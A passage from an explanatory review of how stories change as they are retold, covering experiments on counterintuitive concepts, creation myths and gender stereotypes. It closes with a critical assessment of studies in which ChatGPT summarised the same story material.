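| 2 to 3 | 17 | 13 | 76% |
| More than 3 | 15 | 5 | 33% |

The number of bizarre elements didn't distinguish famous tales from obscure ones. Norenzayan and colleagues chose the range of two to three impossible elements after seeing where the famous tales clustered, which may make the theory look more accurate than if they had fixed the range in advance. Students rated tales in that range as more memorable, but an average of 41% of raters already knew each famous tale, compared with 5% for the obscure ones, so fame could explain the ratings. Google results also count films and picture books, which depend little on memory.

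Other old texts show a similar pattern. Willard and colleagues cite a study of Roman prodigies, reports of unnatural events that the Senate judged genuine or not. Between 218 and 44 BCE, Romans were more likely to record minimally counterintuitive prodigies than merely bizarre or ordinary ones. Norenzayan and colleagues cite an analysis of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, in which conscious beings turn into animals much more often than into lifeless objects. This fits the idea that small departures from expectation spread better than large ones, although the analysis didn't test what Ovid's readers remembered.

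### Impossible, or just surprising?

A rival explanation is that people remember these ideas because they are surprising, and that breaking a basic expectation is only one way to surprise someone. Willard and colleagues describe experiments by Gonce, Upal and others in which the memory advantage disappeared when a story began with "In a dream" or was presented as science fiction. Readers expect magic in fairy tales, too. If surprise causes the memory advantage, the advantage should fade as an idea becomes familiar. Surprise might therefore help a new god catch on, but it wouldn't explain how the god lasts for a thousand years.

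Willard and colleagues found some support for this. People who readily attribute human qualities to animals and machines tended to remember fewer of the objects with minds, presumably because such objects surprised them less. *Memory for expectation-violating concepts* (2014) found that ideas that broke an expectation were more memorable when they were about humans or animals than about plants or objects. This held for cultural expectations as well as basic ones, which is some evidence against a theory that gives basic expectations a special role.

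There is also evidence on the other side. The doubly odd artefacts should have been the most surprising, yet people remembered them less well than the singly odd ones. People would also expect strange things in the museum on another planet, yet the effect is strongest there. Norenzayan and colleagues even suggest that this setting helps produce the effect, while Gonce and Upal's results imply that the setting should remove it. Expectation probably matters, but nobody has shown exactly how. Gregory and Greenway, in *The Mnemonic of Intuitive Ontology Violation is not the Distinctiveness Effect*, tested people of widely different ages in Britain and China and argue that the advantage is separate from the general tendency to remember what stands out.

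The dispute is hard to settle because researchers don't have a firm test for what counts as a violation. Purzycki and Willard (2016), in *MCI theory*, distinguish deep inferences, which come from the evolved structure of the mind, from shallow ones, which are specific and flexible. The theory is about ideas that break deep inferences, but they argue that its supporters haven't shown that religious ideas do this. A thinking statue could be an object with a mind, which breaks an expectation about objects, or a person made of stone, which may not break any. If people naturally think of minds as separable from bodies, as some psychologists believe, even a ghost may be intuitive. Purzycki and Willard also report that the phrase "limping newspaper", which was meant to describe an impossible object, made them picture a wet newspaper.

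The two raters of the Grimm tales agreed closely on their counts, so people can apply the rules consistently. That doesn't show that the rules count the kind of violation Boyer's theory describes. "One or two violations" is a precise prediction only if researchers can say, before they see the results, whether a talking frog has one violation or several.

### Memorable but not believable

Boyer's theory also leaves open why people worship some of these beings and not others. Critics call this the Mickey Mouse problem, because Mickey Mouse, a talking animal, is as minimally counterintuitive as many gods. Being memorable doesn't make an idea believable. Willard and colleagues' participants rated the believability of museum exhibits on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the counterintuitive ones an average of 3.5 and the ordinary ones 6.6. Participants who could win money by betting on which science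 stories were true staked an average of 37 cents on each counterintuitive story and 61 cents on each ordinary one.

In another experiment, each participant bet alongside the researchers' accomplice, who posed as another participant. When the accomplice staked money on certain stories, the odds that the participant would bet on them too rose nearly sevenfold. Verbal endorsement alone had no clear effect. Willard and colleagues conclude that people come to believe unlikely things partly by watching others act on them. Memory may help keep a story about a god in circulation, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make people believe in that god.

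### Two invented creation myths

Most of these experiments compare only impossible content with ordinary content. A real myth also contains quarrels, dangers and rules of conduct, and the audience may care who is telling it. Berl and colleagues tested these influences against each other in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*.

They analysed five real creation stories, including the one in Genesis, then had a professional author write two new ones with similar proportions of each kind of content. In "Muki", a child abandoned by its parents shapes a rugged landscape and its creatures. In "Taka & Toro", two jealous seafaring siblings compete for the friendship of the people they have made. Each story had about 850 words and 270 propositions.

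The 163 participants, from Britain and the United States, heard each story once. A speaker with Received Pronunciation, a prestigious British accent, read one story. A speaker with a less prestigious accent read the other, using a West Country accent for British listeners and a southern inland accent for Americans. After a five-minute memory game, participants said aloud everything they could remember. The experiment measured a single retelling rather than a chain. Participants recalled only 14.3% of the propositions.

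Biological counterintuitive content, such as spiders turning into other animals, had by far the largest advantage in recall. Negative emotional content came next, followed by social content, survival information and, last, the speaker's prestige. Berl and colleagues reported odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, of 7.56 for biological counterintuitive content, 1.86 for survival information and 1.16 for prestige. If a proposition started with a 14% (one in seven) chance of being recalled, these ratios would raise it to about 56% for biological counterintuitive content, 24% for survival information and 16% for a prestigious accent. Participants recalled only 34% of the biological content; the figures differ because the odds ratios come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between listeners and between propositions. The 7.56 estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range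 from 3.9 to 14.6.

Participants recalled physical impossibilities about as often as neutral information. They recalled mental ones less often, although the difference wasn't significant after controlling for other factors. Positive emotions, moral content and explanations of cause and effect had no significant advantage either. These results count against a general preference for the counterintuitive, and Berl and colleagues know of no theory that predicts why biological impossibilities would be easier to remember than other kinds. They suspect the advantage came from the writing. In "Muki", spiders turn into other animals four times in a row, and such repetition is easy to remember whatever it describes.

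The design may also understate the effect of prestige, since an accent gives listeners little reason to defer to a stranger, and a rural accent might even be an advantage on some subjects. Prestige most clearly affected recall of neutral information and everyday social interaction, which suggests that listeners rely more on the speaker's status when the content is less memorable. But content, prestige and all the other measured factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in recall. Adding the differences between individual listeners and individual propositions raised the figure to 52%.

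## Why do retold stories become more gender-stereotyped?

When a story passes through several people, it usually moves towards what they expect of women and men. This is puzzling if people remember what surprises them, because someone retelling a story about a woman who rebuilds engines should then be unlikely to forget the engines. Researchers call a detail stereotype-consistent when it fits common expectations about a group, and stereotype-inconsistent when it goes against them. Derex and colleagues list the better survival of stereotype-consistent details as one of the content biases found in transmission chains.

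There are two main explanations. People may choose details that their listeners will readily accept, or they may misremember in the direction of the stereotype, with small errors adding up from one person to the next. Experiments support both, but most retelling experiments can't separate them, because people have to remember a detail before they can tell it.

### An early lead for the surprising details

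*Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives* (Kashima, 2000) addressed two conflicting findings. People working alone often recalled stereotype-inconsistent details better, but older studies suggested that stereotype-consistent details lasted longer when several people reproduced a story in turn. Kashima passed a story along chains of five people, about a man and a woman whose behaviour sometimes fitted gender stereotypes and sometimes broke them. Early in the chains, people reproduced more of the inconsistent details, at least in some conditions. By the end, the consistent details had survived better.

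A fixed preference can't produce this reversal. If everyone kept 80% of the inconsistent details they read and 70% of the consistent ones, a larger share of the inconsistent details would survive at every step. After five retellings, 33% of them would remain, compared with 17% of the consistent ones. People late in the chain must therefore have treated these details differently from people at the start.

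One plausible reason is that later people read a version that may no longer explain why a character departs from the stereotype. Suppose the original says that a husband does all the cooking because his wife works nights. If a reteller cuts the wife's job to save space, the next person reads about a husband who cooks for no apparent reason, and may drop the cooking or give it to the wife.

Kashima, Lyons and Clark (2013), in *The maintenance of cultural stereotypes in the conversational retelling of narratives*, ran two experiments in which people retold stories in conversation. In both, people emphasised stereotype-consistent details more than inconsistent ones. The inconsistent details sometimes attracted more attention in the conversation, but that attention didn't make people more likely to pass them on.

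*Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation* reports a similar result from Chinese undergraduates, who retold material face to face in chains of four. One text was a research report about men of the Tchambuli, a people of New Guinea, and the other was a fictional story about a football player. Details that fit stereotypes survived better in both. The study was small, with only ten chains for each text, but it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to fiction or written retelling.

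People may also be less keen to repeat bad news when it reflects on them. Kashima and Kostopoulos (2004), in *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping*, had chains of five people retell a story about their own group, with good and bad details that either fitted or contradicted the group's stereotype of itself. The bad details generally dropped out quickly, whereas the bad events had lasted best in the story about the flight to Australia.

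### Details the listener already accepts

Lyons and Kashima (2001) argue in *The reproduction of culture* that people favour stereotype-consistent information when they communicate, so stories become more stereotypical and the stereotype persists. This explanation relies on common ground, the things that people in a conversation all know and know they share.

*The Consensualization of Stereotypes in Small Groups* (Klein, Tindale and Brauer, 2008) describes how new information becomes part of the common ground when one person presents it and the other accepts it, sometimes after a few questions. In the paper's example, a speaker mentions that a friend made strozzapretti and then has to explain that this is a kind of pasta. Penne would probably have needed no explanation. Similarly, a listener who hears that someone's grandmother knits will probably accept this without questions, while one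 who hears that she races motorcycles may want to know how that came about.

Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruscher and Duval (1998) that measured this extra work. Pairs of people learned about a person described as an alcoholic, discussed their impressions for three minutes and then described the person to an imaginary mutual friend. Pairs spent longer describing the stereotype-inconsistent details when each partner had read different ones than when both had read the same ones. There was no such difference for the consistent details. The result supports the claim that inconsistent details are harder to establish, but these pairs responded by spending more time on them. The extra effort can explain why such details disappear from a chain only if speakers often avoid it.

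Speakers also have a social reason to stick to what others already know. According to Klein et al., Wittenbaum et al. found that pairs who discussed information they both had rated themselves and each other as more competent than pairs who discussed information only one of them had. Clark and Kashima (2007) argue that stereotypes help people connect with others in their community. In related work by Clark, people were more likely to communicate a stereotype-consistent detail the more they thought it fit the common ground.

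Familiar information is also more likely to come up in a group because more people know it, even if nobody is trying to please the others. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to only one of three people has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A model of this kind fitted the results of Stasser and Titus's experiments on group decisions fairly well. Almost everyone knows the common gender stereotypes, so they should come up often even among people who don't believe them.

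Communication can create stereotypes as well as preserve them. *The “saying is repeating” effect* (Bratanova and Kashima) reports three studies in which a new stereotype arose when people adjusted what they said to suit an audience, and then spread as pairs of people talked.

### Memory errors that lean the same way

A chain of retellings could become more stereotyped even if nobody cared what the listener thought. People who forget a detail may fill the gap with what they expect, and the next person can't tell which details are guesses. Xu and Griffiths (2010) reproduce an example from Bartlett, in which each participant redrew an Egyptian hieroglyph from memory. The original looked like an owl, but by the end of the chain the drawing looked like a cat.

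A simple model describes the process. Let *s* be the share of descriptions that fit the stereotype, *f* the share that a person forgets and replaces with guesses, and *g* the share of those guesses that fit the stereotype. In the next version, the share of descriptions that fit the stereotype is (1 − *f*)*s* + *fg*.

Suppose the material is balanced (*s* = 50%), everyone forgets half of it and 60% of their guesses fit the stereotype. The first person raises the share to 55%, the second to 57.5% and the fourth to about 59%. If the material had started at 90%, the same people would have lowered the share to 75%, then 67.5%. Both chains approach 60%, which is called an attractor because the material drifts towards it from any starting point. In this model, the attractor equals the percentage of guesses that fit the stereotype, and the amount of forgetting affects only how fast the chain approaches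 it.

Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, tested whether memory alone could bring gender stereotypes back into balanced material. They gave six traits to each of eight women and eight men shown in photographs. Two traits were stereotypically feminine, such as "caring", two were stereotypically masculine, such as "arrogant", and two were neutral, such as "secretive". As a group, the women had the same traits as the men.

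Participants studied each face and its traits three times, for 20 seconds each time. They then saw each face again and picked six traits from a list of 48, guessing if they were unsure. Their answers, right or wrong, became the study material for the next person. Each chain had four people. None of them knew that anyone would learn from their answers, so they had no reason to tailor their answers to an audience.

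The first three experiments each had 64 participants in 16 chains. The fourth had 256 in 64 chains, split between mixed-sex and single-sex sets of faces. The table gives the share of all chosen traits that were consistent or inconsistent with the stereotype for the sex of the person described. The remaining traits were neutral.

| Faces and setting | Consistent, first person | Consistent, fourth person | Inconsistent, first person | Inconsistent, fourth person |
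|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, no occupation | 31% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| Women and men, feminine-sounding teams | 36% | 41% | 34% | 29% |
| Women and men, masculine-sounding teams | 36% | 44% | 32% | 27% |
| The same with new faces | 35% | 41% | 33% | 28% |
| Only women or only men, masculine-sounding teams | 33% | 36% | 34% | 37% |

In the first experiment, stereotype-consistent choices increased along the chain, but at the end they were not reliably more common than inconsistent ones. Dallimore and colleagues then placed the people in invented workplace teams, with names such as "community outreach" for a feminine setting and "mobility analysts" for a masculine one. In both settings, consistent choices clearly outnumbered inconsistent ones by the fourth person. The fourth experiment repeated this result for the masculine setting with new faces, but stereotypes did not return when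 all the faces were of one sex. People may rely less on gender when they aren't comparing women with men.

There is less evidence that the feminine setting strengthened the effect. When Dallimore and colleagues compared the first three experiments, only the masculine setting differed reliably from the one without occupations. The stereotype was also stronger for the men in the photographs than for the women.

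The first person in a chain showed no reliable preference for stereotype-consistent choices in any of the four experiments, so testing only individuals would not have revealed one. Across the first three experiments, the first person raised the share of these choices by less than one percentage point. The fourth person raised it by 4.5 points, more than half of the total increase.

The simple model above predicts the opposite, with each step smaller than the last. It assumes that everyone's guesses lean equally towards the stereotype, but these participants seem to have made more stereotyped guesses after studying more stereotyped material. Dallimore and colleagues likewise describe an interaction between what people bring to the task and the material they study. They added this analysis during peer review and had not preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) their plans for any of the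 experiments, so the result needs to be tested again.

Most of the final gap between stereotype-consistent and inconsistent choices came from mistakes. In the first three experiments combined, 26% of the fourth person's choices were wrong and consistent, and 18% were wrong and inconsistent. The gap was smaller for correct choices, with 16% consistent and 13% inconsistent. Even that gap may not reflect better memory, because a stereotyped guess is more likely to be right when the material has become stereotyped.

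This may help explain why researchers disagree about what individuals remember. Kashima started from findings that people often recall details that contradict stereotypes better, while Dallimore and colleagues cite meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) as evidence that people recall stereotypical details better, though they acknowledge another interpretation. The results could depend heavily on whether a test invites guesses. Someone who has forgotten whether Anna or Tom fixed the car may guess Tom if the test requires an answer, but leave the repair out of a written story.

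For the same reason, the experiment probably isn't a good guide to how quickly ordinary stories change. Participants had to choose six traits for every face, however little they remembered, and wrong choices far outnumbered right ones. In conversation, people who have forgotten a detail can leave it out. Also, all the faces were of young White adults in an office setting, and most participants were young White women, although the third experiment had equal numbers of women and men.

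### New stereotypes from random material

Everyone in those chains already knew what people expect of women and men. In *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, Martin, Hutchison and colleagues asked whether stereotypes could form about groups nobody had heard of. They drew 27 "aliens" by combining three colours, three shapes and three ways of moving, and gave each alien six traits at random from a list of 48.

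The participants were 168 students in 24 chains of seven. Each studied only 13 aliens and then chose traits for all 27. Most didn't realise that some of the aliens in the test were new. The experimenters randomly picked 13 aliens from each person's answers and gave them, with the traits that person had chosen, to the next person to study. As in the experiments on gender, participants did not know they were part of a chain.

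On average, the first person's answers matched the original traits 15% of the time, while the seventh person's matched the sixth person's 46% of the time. The number of different traits in use fell from 39 to 22. In every chain, aliens that shared two features, such as colour and shape, came to share more traits than expected by chance. By the end of one chain, blue aliens were mostly sensible and successful, while green ones were vulgar.

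These beliefs no longer reflected the original information, since only 13% of the traits at the end matched the ones the aliens had started with, about what chance would produce. But from the second person onwards, participants described aliens they had never studied in ways that matched the previous person's answers better than chance. They had learned the previous person's beliefs about a whole category and applied them to new members, as people do when they apply a stereotype to a stranger.

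Memory pushed every chain towards simpler categories, but which traits went with which colour was arbitrary. In another chain from *How societal stereotypes might form and evolve via cumulative cultural evolution* (Martin, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017), green aliens were arrogant and pushy and red ones were shy. But people share expectations about which traits go with women and which go with men, so errors in separate chains can go in the same direction.

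Martin, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that real stereotypes can start from a small difference between groups or from a chance experience. Only about 6% of Scottish people have red hair, but that is a higher share than in other nations, so people who notice the difference may associate Scots with red hair. Someone who happens to meet several stingy Scots may conclude that Scots in general are stingy. Most of these chance impressions differ between observers and cancel out, but a few may occur often enough to spread.

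### A reteller with no audience and no forgetting

The experiments on faces and aliens show that memory can produce stereotypes without communication. The stories in retelling chains might therefore have become more stereotyped even without a listener, which weakens the argument that they did so because people want to get on with their listeners. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the faces experiment removed the audience but did not measure how much an audience would have added, and the work on common ground gives good reasons to expect that it would add something.

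The two processes can also reinforce each other. Kashima, Bain and Perfors, in *The Psychology of Cultural Dynamics*, describe a study in which pairs of New Yorkers discussed their memories of the September 11 attacks. Afterwards, participants recognised undiscussed memories more slowly and less accurately if these were related to memories that had come up. Someone who leaves out an awkward detail for the listener's sake may therefore help both of them forget it.

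A reteller might have no listener to please and keep the whole text in front of it. If stereotype-consistent details survive because listeners accept them more easily, this reteller has no reason to favour them. When shortening a text, it might even do better to keep the inconsistent details, because readers could guess many of the consistent ones. If the cause is forgetting, then *f* is zero in the model and the share of stereotype-consistent details stays exactly the same from one version to the next, whatever the reteller would have guessed.

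A language model summarising a short text comes close to this case, although fine-tuning on people's ratings gives it something like an audience to satisfy. Without that influence, neither explanation predicts that the model itself will make a story more stereotyped. If it still does, it may have learned the preference from text that people's forgetting and tact had already shaped. A learned preference could appear in the very first summary, before errors build up along a chain and without an early stage in which surprising details survive better. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT did favour stereotype-consistent details from the first step.

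## Does a language model keep the same content as people when it retells a story?

In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had ChatGPT shorten stories from five human experiments, and it showed the same broad preferences as people. This is still the most direct evidence that a language model reproduces human content biases. It is fairly convincing for the stories and the version of ChatGPT they used, but it gives little idea of whether the model's preferences were stronger or weaker than people's. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a newer model.

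### Five human experiments, rerun with ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT with its default settings, and registered their predictions in advance. They took their material from five studies that had found biases in people: Kashima's on gender stereotypes, Bebbington and colleagues' on bad news, Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar's on gossip, Blaine and Boyer's on threats, and Berl and colleagues' on creation myths.

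In four of the experiments, ChatGPT summarised each story three times in succession, in five separate chains. The prompt asked for a summary, "making sure to make it shorter, if necessary you can omit some information". The threat experiment used a different task and had five steps. The researchers chose these small numbers because, in trial runs, ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt hardly varied and most of the change came at the first step.

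One of the two researchers checked each summary for the items in the original story. A third coder, who didn't know the predictions, checked the summaries again in every experiment except the one on threats, where the coding required no interpretation. The coders agreed well, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Each experiment's main result is a coefficient that estimates the difference in retention between two kinds of content. A coefficient of 0.10 means that, averaged over the steps, ChatGPT kept 10 percentage points more of one kind than of the other, for example 40% instead of 30%. All the differences in the table were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. The last column converts the coefficients into numbers of items.

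| Favoured content | Compared with | Coefficient | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 0.058 | One item, out of 19 that fit and 16 that don't |
| Bad events | Good events | 0.117 | One event in 8 |
| Negative versions of ambiguous events | Other versions | 0.183 | One and a half events in 8 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 0.321 | Nine statements in 28 |
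| Threats | Neutral statements | 0.523 | Both threats, against half of the neutral statements |
| Negative, social and biologically impossible content | Other content in the myths | 0.076 | Eight statements in 100 |

These coefficients are averages over a whole chain, so they don't show whether a gap widened from step to step. They also don't show how far the balance of the text shifted. With a gap of 11.7 points, an evenly balanced story would become 61% bad news if the model kept 20% of the good events, but only 54% if it kept 60% of them.

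### A dinner party and a flight

In Kashima's story, Sarah and James are expecting James's employer for dinner, and his promotion depends on the evening. Some details fit gender stereotypes. Sarah has promised to cook and gets her hair done, while James picks the wine and later watches sport on television. But James also vacuums the house and arranges the flowers, and Sarah stays at the pub with her squash friends for so long that James has to start on the dessert, which goes against the stereotypes.

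ChatGPT kept more of the stereotypical details, but the gap was only about one item. A general preference for the plot probably doesn't explain it. By the original study's coding, 10 of the 16 details that contradict stereotypes matter to the plot, compared with 9 of the 19 that fit them, so a reteller who cared only about the plot should have slightly favored the details that contradict stereotypes. But the gap is small enough that a couple of essential details could account for all of it. The employer's visit and the promotion, for example, both count as stereotypical, and a summary without them would make little sense.

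The story about bad news follows Sarah, who is flying to Britain, through eight good events, eight bad ones and eight ambiguous ones. (The article describes a flight to Australia, but the text given to ChatGPT has Britain as the destination.) Her seatbelt is broken, she can't find her gate, and the man beside her has "a nasty cold". She also gets an upgrade to business class and finds money on the ground. ChatGPT kept more of the bad events than the good ones, by a margin of about one in eight. But the broken seatbelt is the reason for the upgrade, so a summary might mention it just to explain the upgrade. Piers Kelly raised the same problem with the human version of the experiment, that plots often depend on bad events.

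ChatGPT also tended to turn ambiguous events into bad ones, as people had. For example, Sarah sees a young man take an old woman's bag at the airport, and he could be helping her or robbing her. This result doesn't depend on what the model left out, so it is better evidence of negativity than the first result. Some of the events are not very ambiguous, though. Sarah is "surprised by the condition of the toilet", and most readers would probably assume it was dirty. A model that calls it dirty may just be interpreting the sentence as its author would expect.

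### Nancy and the forest fires

The difference between social and non-social information was much larger, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield had changed the original material. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar had used separate paragraphs about the forest fires, the swimming pool, the missed lecture and the affair. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined them in that order into one story about Nancy, with an opening sentence that makes her a student in Colorado.

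ChatGPT has a good reason to drop the non-social content from the merged story, because Nancy has nothing to do with the fires or global warming. A competent editor would probably cut both even without a preference for social information. The affair is both the most dramatic episode and the ending. The researchers didn't vary the order, so they couldn't tell whether the affair was kept because of its content or its position.

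Gossip also did significantly better than the story about the swimming pool, which explains most of the overall advantage for social information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield see this as a difference from the human results, because the original study found no difference between the two stories. They suggest that ChatGPT may respond more to emotional, and particularly negative, social information than to social information in general. The difference from humans may be smaller than they thought, because the later reanalysis of the human data found that people also recalled the gossip more accurately. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT favors gossip than that it favors all social information.

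### What to tell a friend about running shoes

In the test on threats, ChatGPT chose from a list, as Blaine and Boyer's volunteers had, instead of writing a summary. It read a report on one of their three products. Each report contained eight statements, of which two were threats, two were other drawbacks and four were neutral. The running shoes, for example, could cause sprained ankles (a threat), might smell (a drawback) and came in many shapes and sizes (neutral). The prompt said a friend wanted to buy the product and asked which statements were most important for making a good decision. ChatGPT cut one statement at a time until three remained.

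The published figures imply that ChatGPT practically never dropped a threat. It had to keep seven, six, five, four and then three of the eight statements, an average of five. If both threats always survived, an average of three of the other six statements survived too. The researchers report that drawbacks survived 7 percentage points more often than neutral statements, so retention would have averaged about 55% for drawbacks and 48% for neutral statements. Threats would then have survived 52 percentage points more often than neutral statements, which matches the published coefficient of 0.523. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT always returned the number of statements the prompt asked for.

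The coefficient was therefore about as high as the task allowed, given the results for the other statements. It also depends on the length of the chain. Only one statement is gone after the first choice, so threats can lead neutral statements by at most 25 points at that stage. The coefficient for threats is nine times the one for stereotypes, but this doesn't mean ChatGPT is nine times as biased towards threats as towards stereotypes.

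The printed prompts also list the threats first. Blaine and Boyer had randomised the order for their human participants, but it's unclear from the supplement whether the order varied for ChatGPT. If it didn't, a tendency to choose statements near the top could have led ChatGPT to keep more of the threats. That tendency can't fully explain the result, because a model that cut from the bottom would have kept 90% of the drawbacks and 30% of the neutral statements on average, a far larger gap than 7 points.

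Even if order played no part, the result may not show anything undesirable. Someone choosing a hair dye needs a warning about severe allergic reactions more than they need to know that the company has an online colour selector. ChatGPT selected the same kind of information for a friend as people did, and in this case the selection seems right.

### Did the impossible spiders survive?

The study's abstract lists "biologically counterintuitive" content among the things that ChatGPT favoured. The main analysis doesn't establish this, because for the two creation myths the researchers combined biological impossibilities, social information and negative emotion into one category and compared it with everything else they had coded.

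A combined category like this can do well even if one part of it does not. If ChatGPT kept 10 points more of the negative and social content than of the rest, but showed no preference for spiders that grow from a man's beard, the category would still have come out ahead. The previous experiments give some reason to expect this, since they found an advantage for bad events and gossip.

The supplement plots the retention of biological impossibilities on their own for each myth, but gives no coefficient or statistical test for them. These had by far the largest advantage when people recalled the same myths. The combined coefficient of 0.076 can't show whether ChatGPT also favored them strongly, or at all.

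The comparison category also has problems. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports that people also recalled survival information better than neutral content, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted it as "other" content. If ChatGPT also retains survival information better, their comparison would understate how closely it resembles people. Some statements also fit both sides of the comparison. For instance, the elders' disapproval of a marriage counts as gossip, which was predicted to survive, and as moral content, which was not.

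This experiment compares kinds of statement within a myth, so it also doesn't test the idea that one or two impossible elements help people remember an otherwise ordinary story. Testing that idea on a model would require comparing whole stories with different numbers of impossible elements.

### From the first summary

People in Kashima's chains at first reproduced more of the details that contradicted stereotypes, and only later reproduced more of the stereotypical ones. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from the first summary onward. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the difference arises because human biases can act at several points (attention, memory and the decision to pass something on), whereas a model's bias can come only from its training material.

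In all the story experiments, most of the change happened at the first step, and ChatGPT's version stayed largely stable after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to reveal these biases. This makes the finding more relevant to everyday use, since people usually ask a model for one summary, not three in a row. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) later found something similar for how certain a text sounds. When language models paraphrased text repeatedly, most of the distortion in one of the datasets came from the first rewrite.

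It also means that the second and third summaries add little evidence, because they mostly repeat what the first one kept. The fifteen summaries of a story therefore provide not much more evidence than five would.

### Five runs are not five people

Five people retelling a story rely on five different memories, but five runs of ChatGPT come from one model and differ only because the program picks its words partly at random. If all five runs keep the broken seatbelt, a sixth probably will too. But the runs don't show how a different model would treat the seatbelt, or how this one would treat a different story.

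The significance tests have the same limitation. They show that the gaps are larger than the variation between runs. Because ChatGPT's runs varied little, a difference of about one item in the dinner-party story could be statistically significant. By contrast, Bebbington and colleagues had 92 human chains for the flight story. Making up the difference would take more stories rather than more runs of ChatGPT, because each story has its own peculiarities of plot and wording.

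The five experiments partly support one another. They used different texts, and all the predicted differences appeared. If the results came only from quirks of the writing, some should have gone the other way. However, Acerbi and Stubbersfield chose studies that had found a bias in people, and mostly reused those studies' texts. People may have kept the bad events in the flight story because those events happened to matter more to the plot. A model that summarises competently would then keep them for the same reason, and its results would match people's without either having a general preference for bad news.

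Derex and colleagues take the result as a sign that the biases found in the laboratory also exist in wider human culture, since the models learned from human text. The argument holds only if ChatGPT has a general preference that it applies to any story. Agreement between ChatGPT and people on the original stories is weaker evidence of such a preference than agreement on new ones would have been.

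### The prompt and the training text

Shortening a story requires deciding what matters in it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think it unlikely that their prompt alone produced the biases, but they tried no other wording for the summaries and acknowledge that even slight changes could affect the output unpredictably. They suggest asking a model to elaborate on a story, make it funny or adapt it to a particular audience. A journalist who asks for "the key points" and a parent who asks for a bedtime version might get summaries from the same model that keep quite different parts of the story.

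*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) shows how to test the effect of an instruction's wording. A later version of the model behind ChatGPT passed 20 texts along chains, with 100 chains for each of three instructions: to relay them as accurately as possible, simply to relay them, or to relay them as inaccurately as possible. The study didn't compare good news with bad, but the same design would show whether a content bias persists when the instruction changes.

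ChatGPT's training text may also have included some of the stories, since they come from published experiments, some with materials online. Exposure to a story would not by itself make a model drop the good news from it. But if the training text included human retellings, or articles describing which details people remember, the model could have learned the expected result for those particular stories. This seems a less serious problem than the small number of stories, and testing new stories with the same contrasts would address both.

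### Was ChatGPT more biased than people?

We can't answer this question from the experiments because the only human figures come from the original studies, which analysed their data differently and usually tested people's memory. The 11.7-point gap in ChatGPT's summaries could be larger or smaller than the gap people would produce if they summarised the same page.

The gossip result comes closest to suggesting that ChatGPT has a stronger bias than people, but there the researchers had also merged the texts. ChatGPT did magnify the favoured content relative to the source material, but the study didn't test whether it magnified human preferences.

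### People and ChatGPT with the same instructions

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024) compared people and the model more closely, although it measured different things. Fritz Breithaupt and his co-authors used 116 short stories that volunteers had written to be happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad, without naming the emotion. In an earlier study, 348 people had retold these stories in chains of three. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same stories and instructions, including a request to read for at least 40 seconds. They used separate accounts so that ChatGPT couldn't draw on earlier versions.

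Hundreds of human readers rated the happiness and sadness of the stories, and these ratings stayed almost level across retellings by both people and ChatGPT. But the texts changed differently. ChatGPT wrote a much shorter version at the first step and then mostly replaced words with synonyms. People shortened the stories gradually, and at every step 55–60% of the concepts in their versions were new.

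One story is about a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild. He likes to talk politics with the neighbours, who say they have work to do to get away from him. By the third human retelling, the man and his wife fight over politics, and she prefers to spend her time with the grandson. ChatGPT's third version is still close to its first. It keeps the old man at the window but does not show that the neighbours are making an excuse, only that they "decline due to work".

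This casts doubt on Acerbi and Stubbersfield's claim that most of the change in the human experiments came at the first step, as it did with ChatGPT. Breithaupt's participants invented material throughout. The difference may come from what the researchers counted, because checking a retelling against a list of the original items would miss a quarrel that the third person in the chain made up.

The steady emotions seem to conflict with the finding that ChatGPT favours bad events. Breithaupt and his co-authors suggest that retellers may keep negative details but balance them with new material. This is plausible for people, who added a great deal, but less so for ChatGPT, which added little after its first version.

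A simpler explanation is that the stories differed. Each of Breithaupt's stories had a dominant mood, whereas the flight story has equal numbers of good and bad events. A model that tends to keep bad events over good ones has few bad events to keep in a happy story, so the story can stay happy when the model shortens it. The results are still evidence against the stronger claim that ChatGPT makes every story it retells gloomier.

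### What about newer models?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is very old by the standards of late 2026, and they warned that their results might not hold for later models. They expected most of the biases to persist, because developers train models to avoid harmful output and would probably not consider a preference for gossip or bad news harmful. They thought gender stereotypes were the most likely exception, but noted that these still appeared in small experiments with early versions of GPT-4.

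No one appears to have published a replication of the five experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. Acerbi and Stubbersfield were still presenting the original ChatGPT results at a conference in July 2025. Other researchers have studied how newer models rewrite text, sometimes on a much larger scale, but to answer different questions. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three families of models rewrite 2,000 news articles and looked for distorted facts. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked properties of whole texts, such as positivity and toxicity, rather than whether particular events survived.

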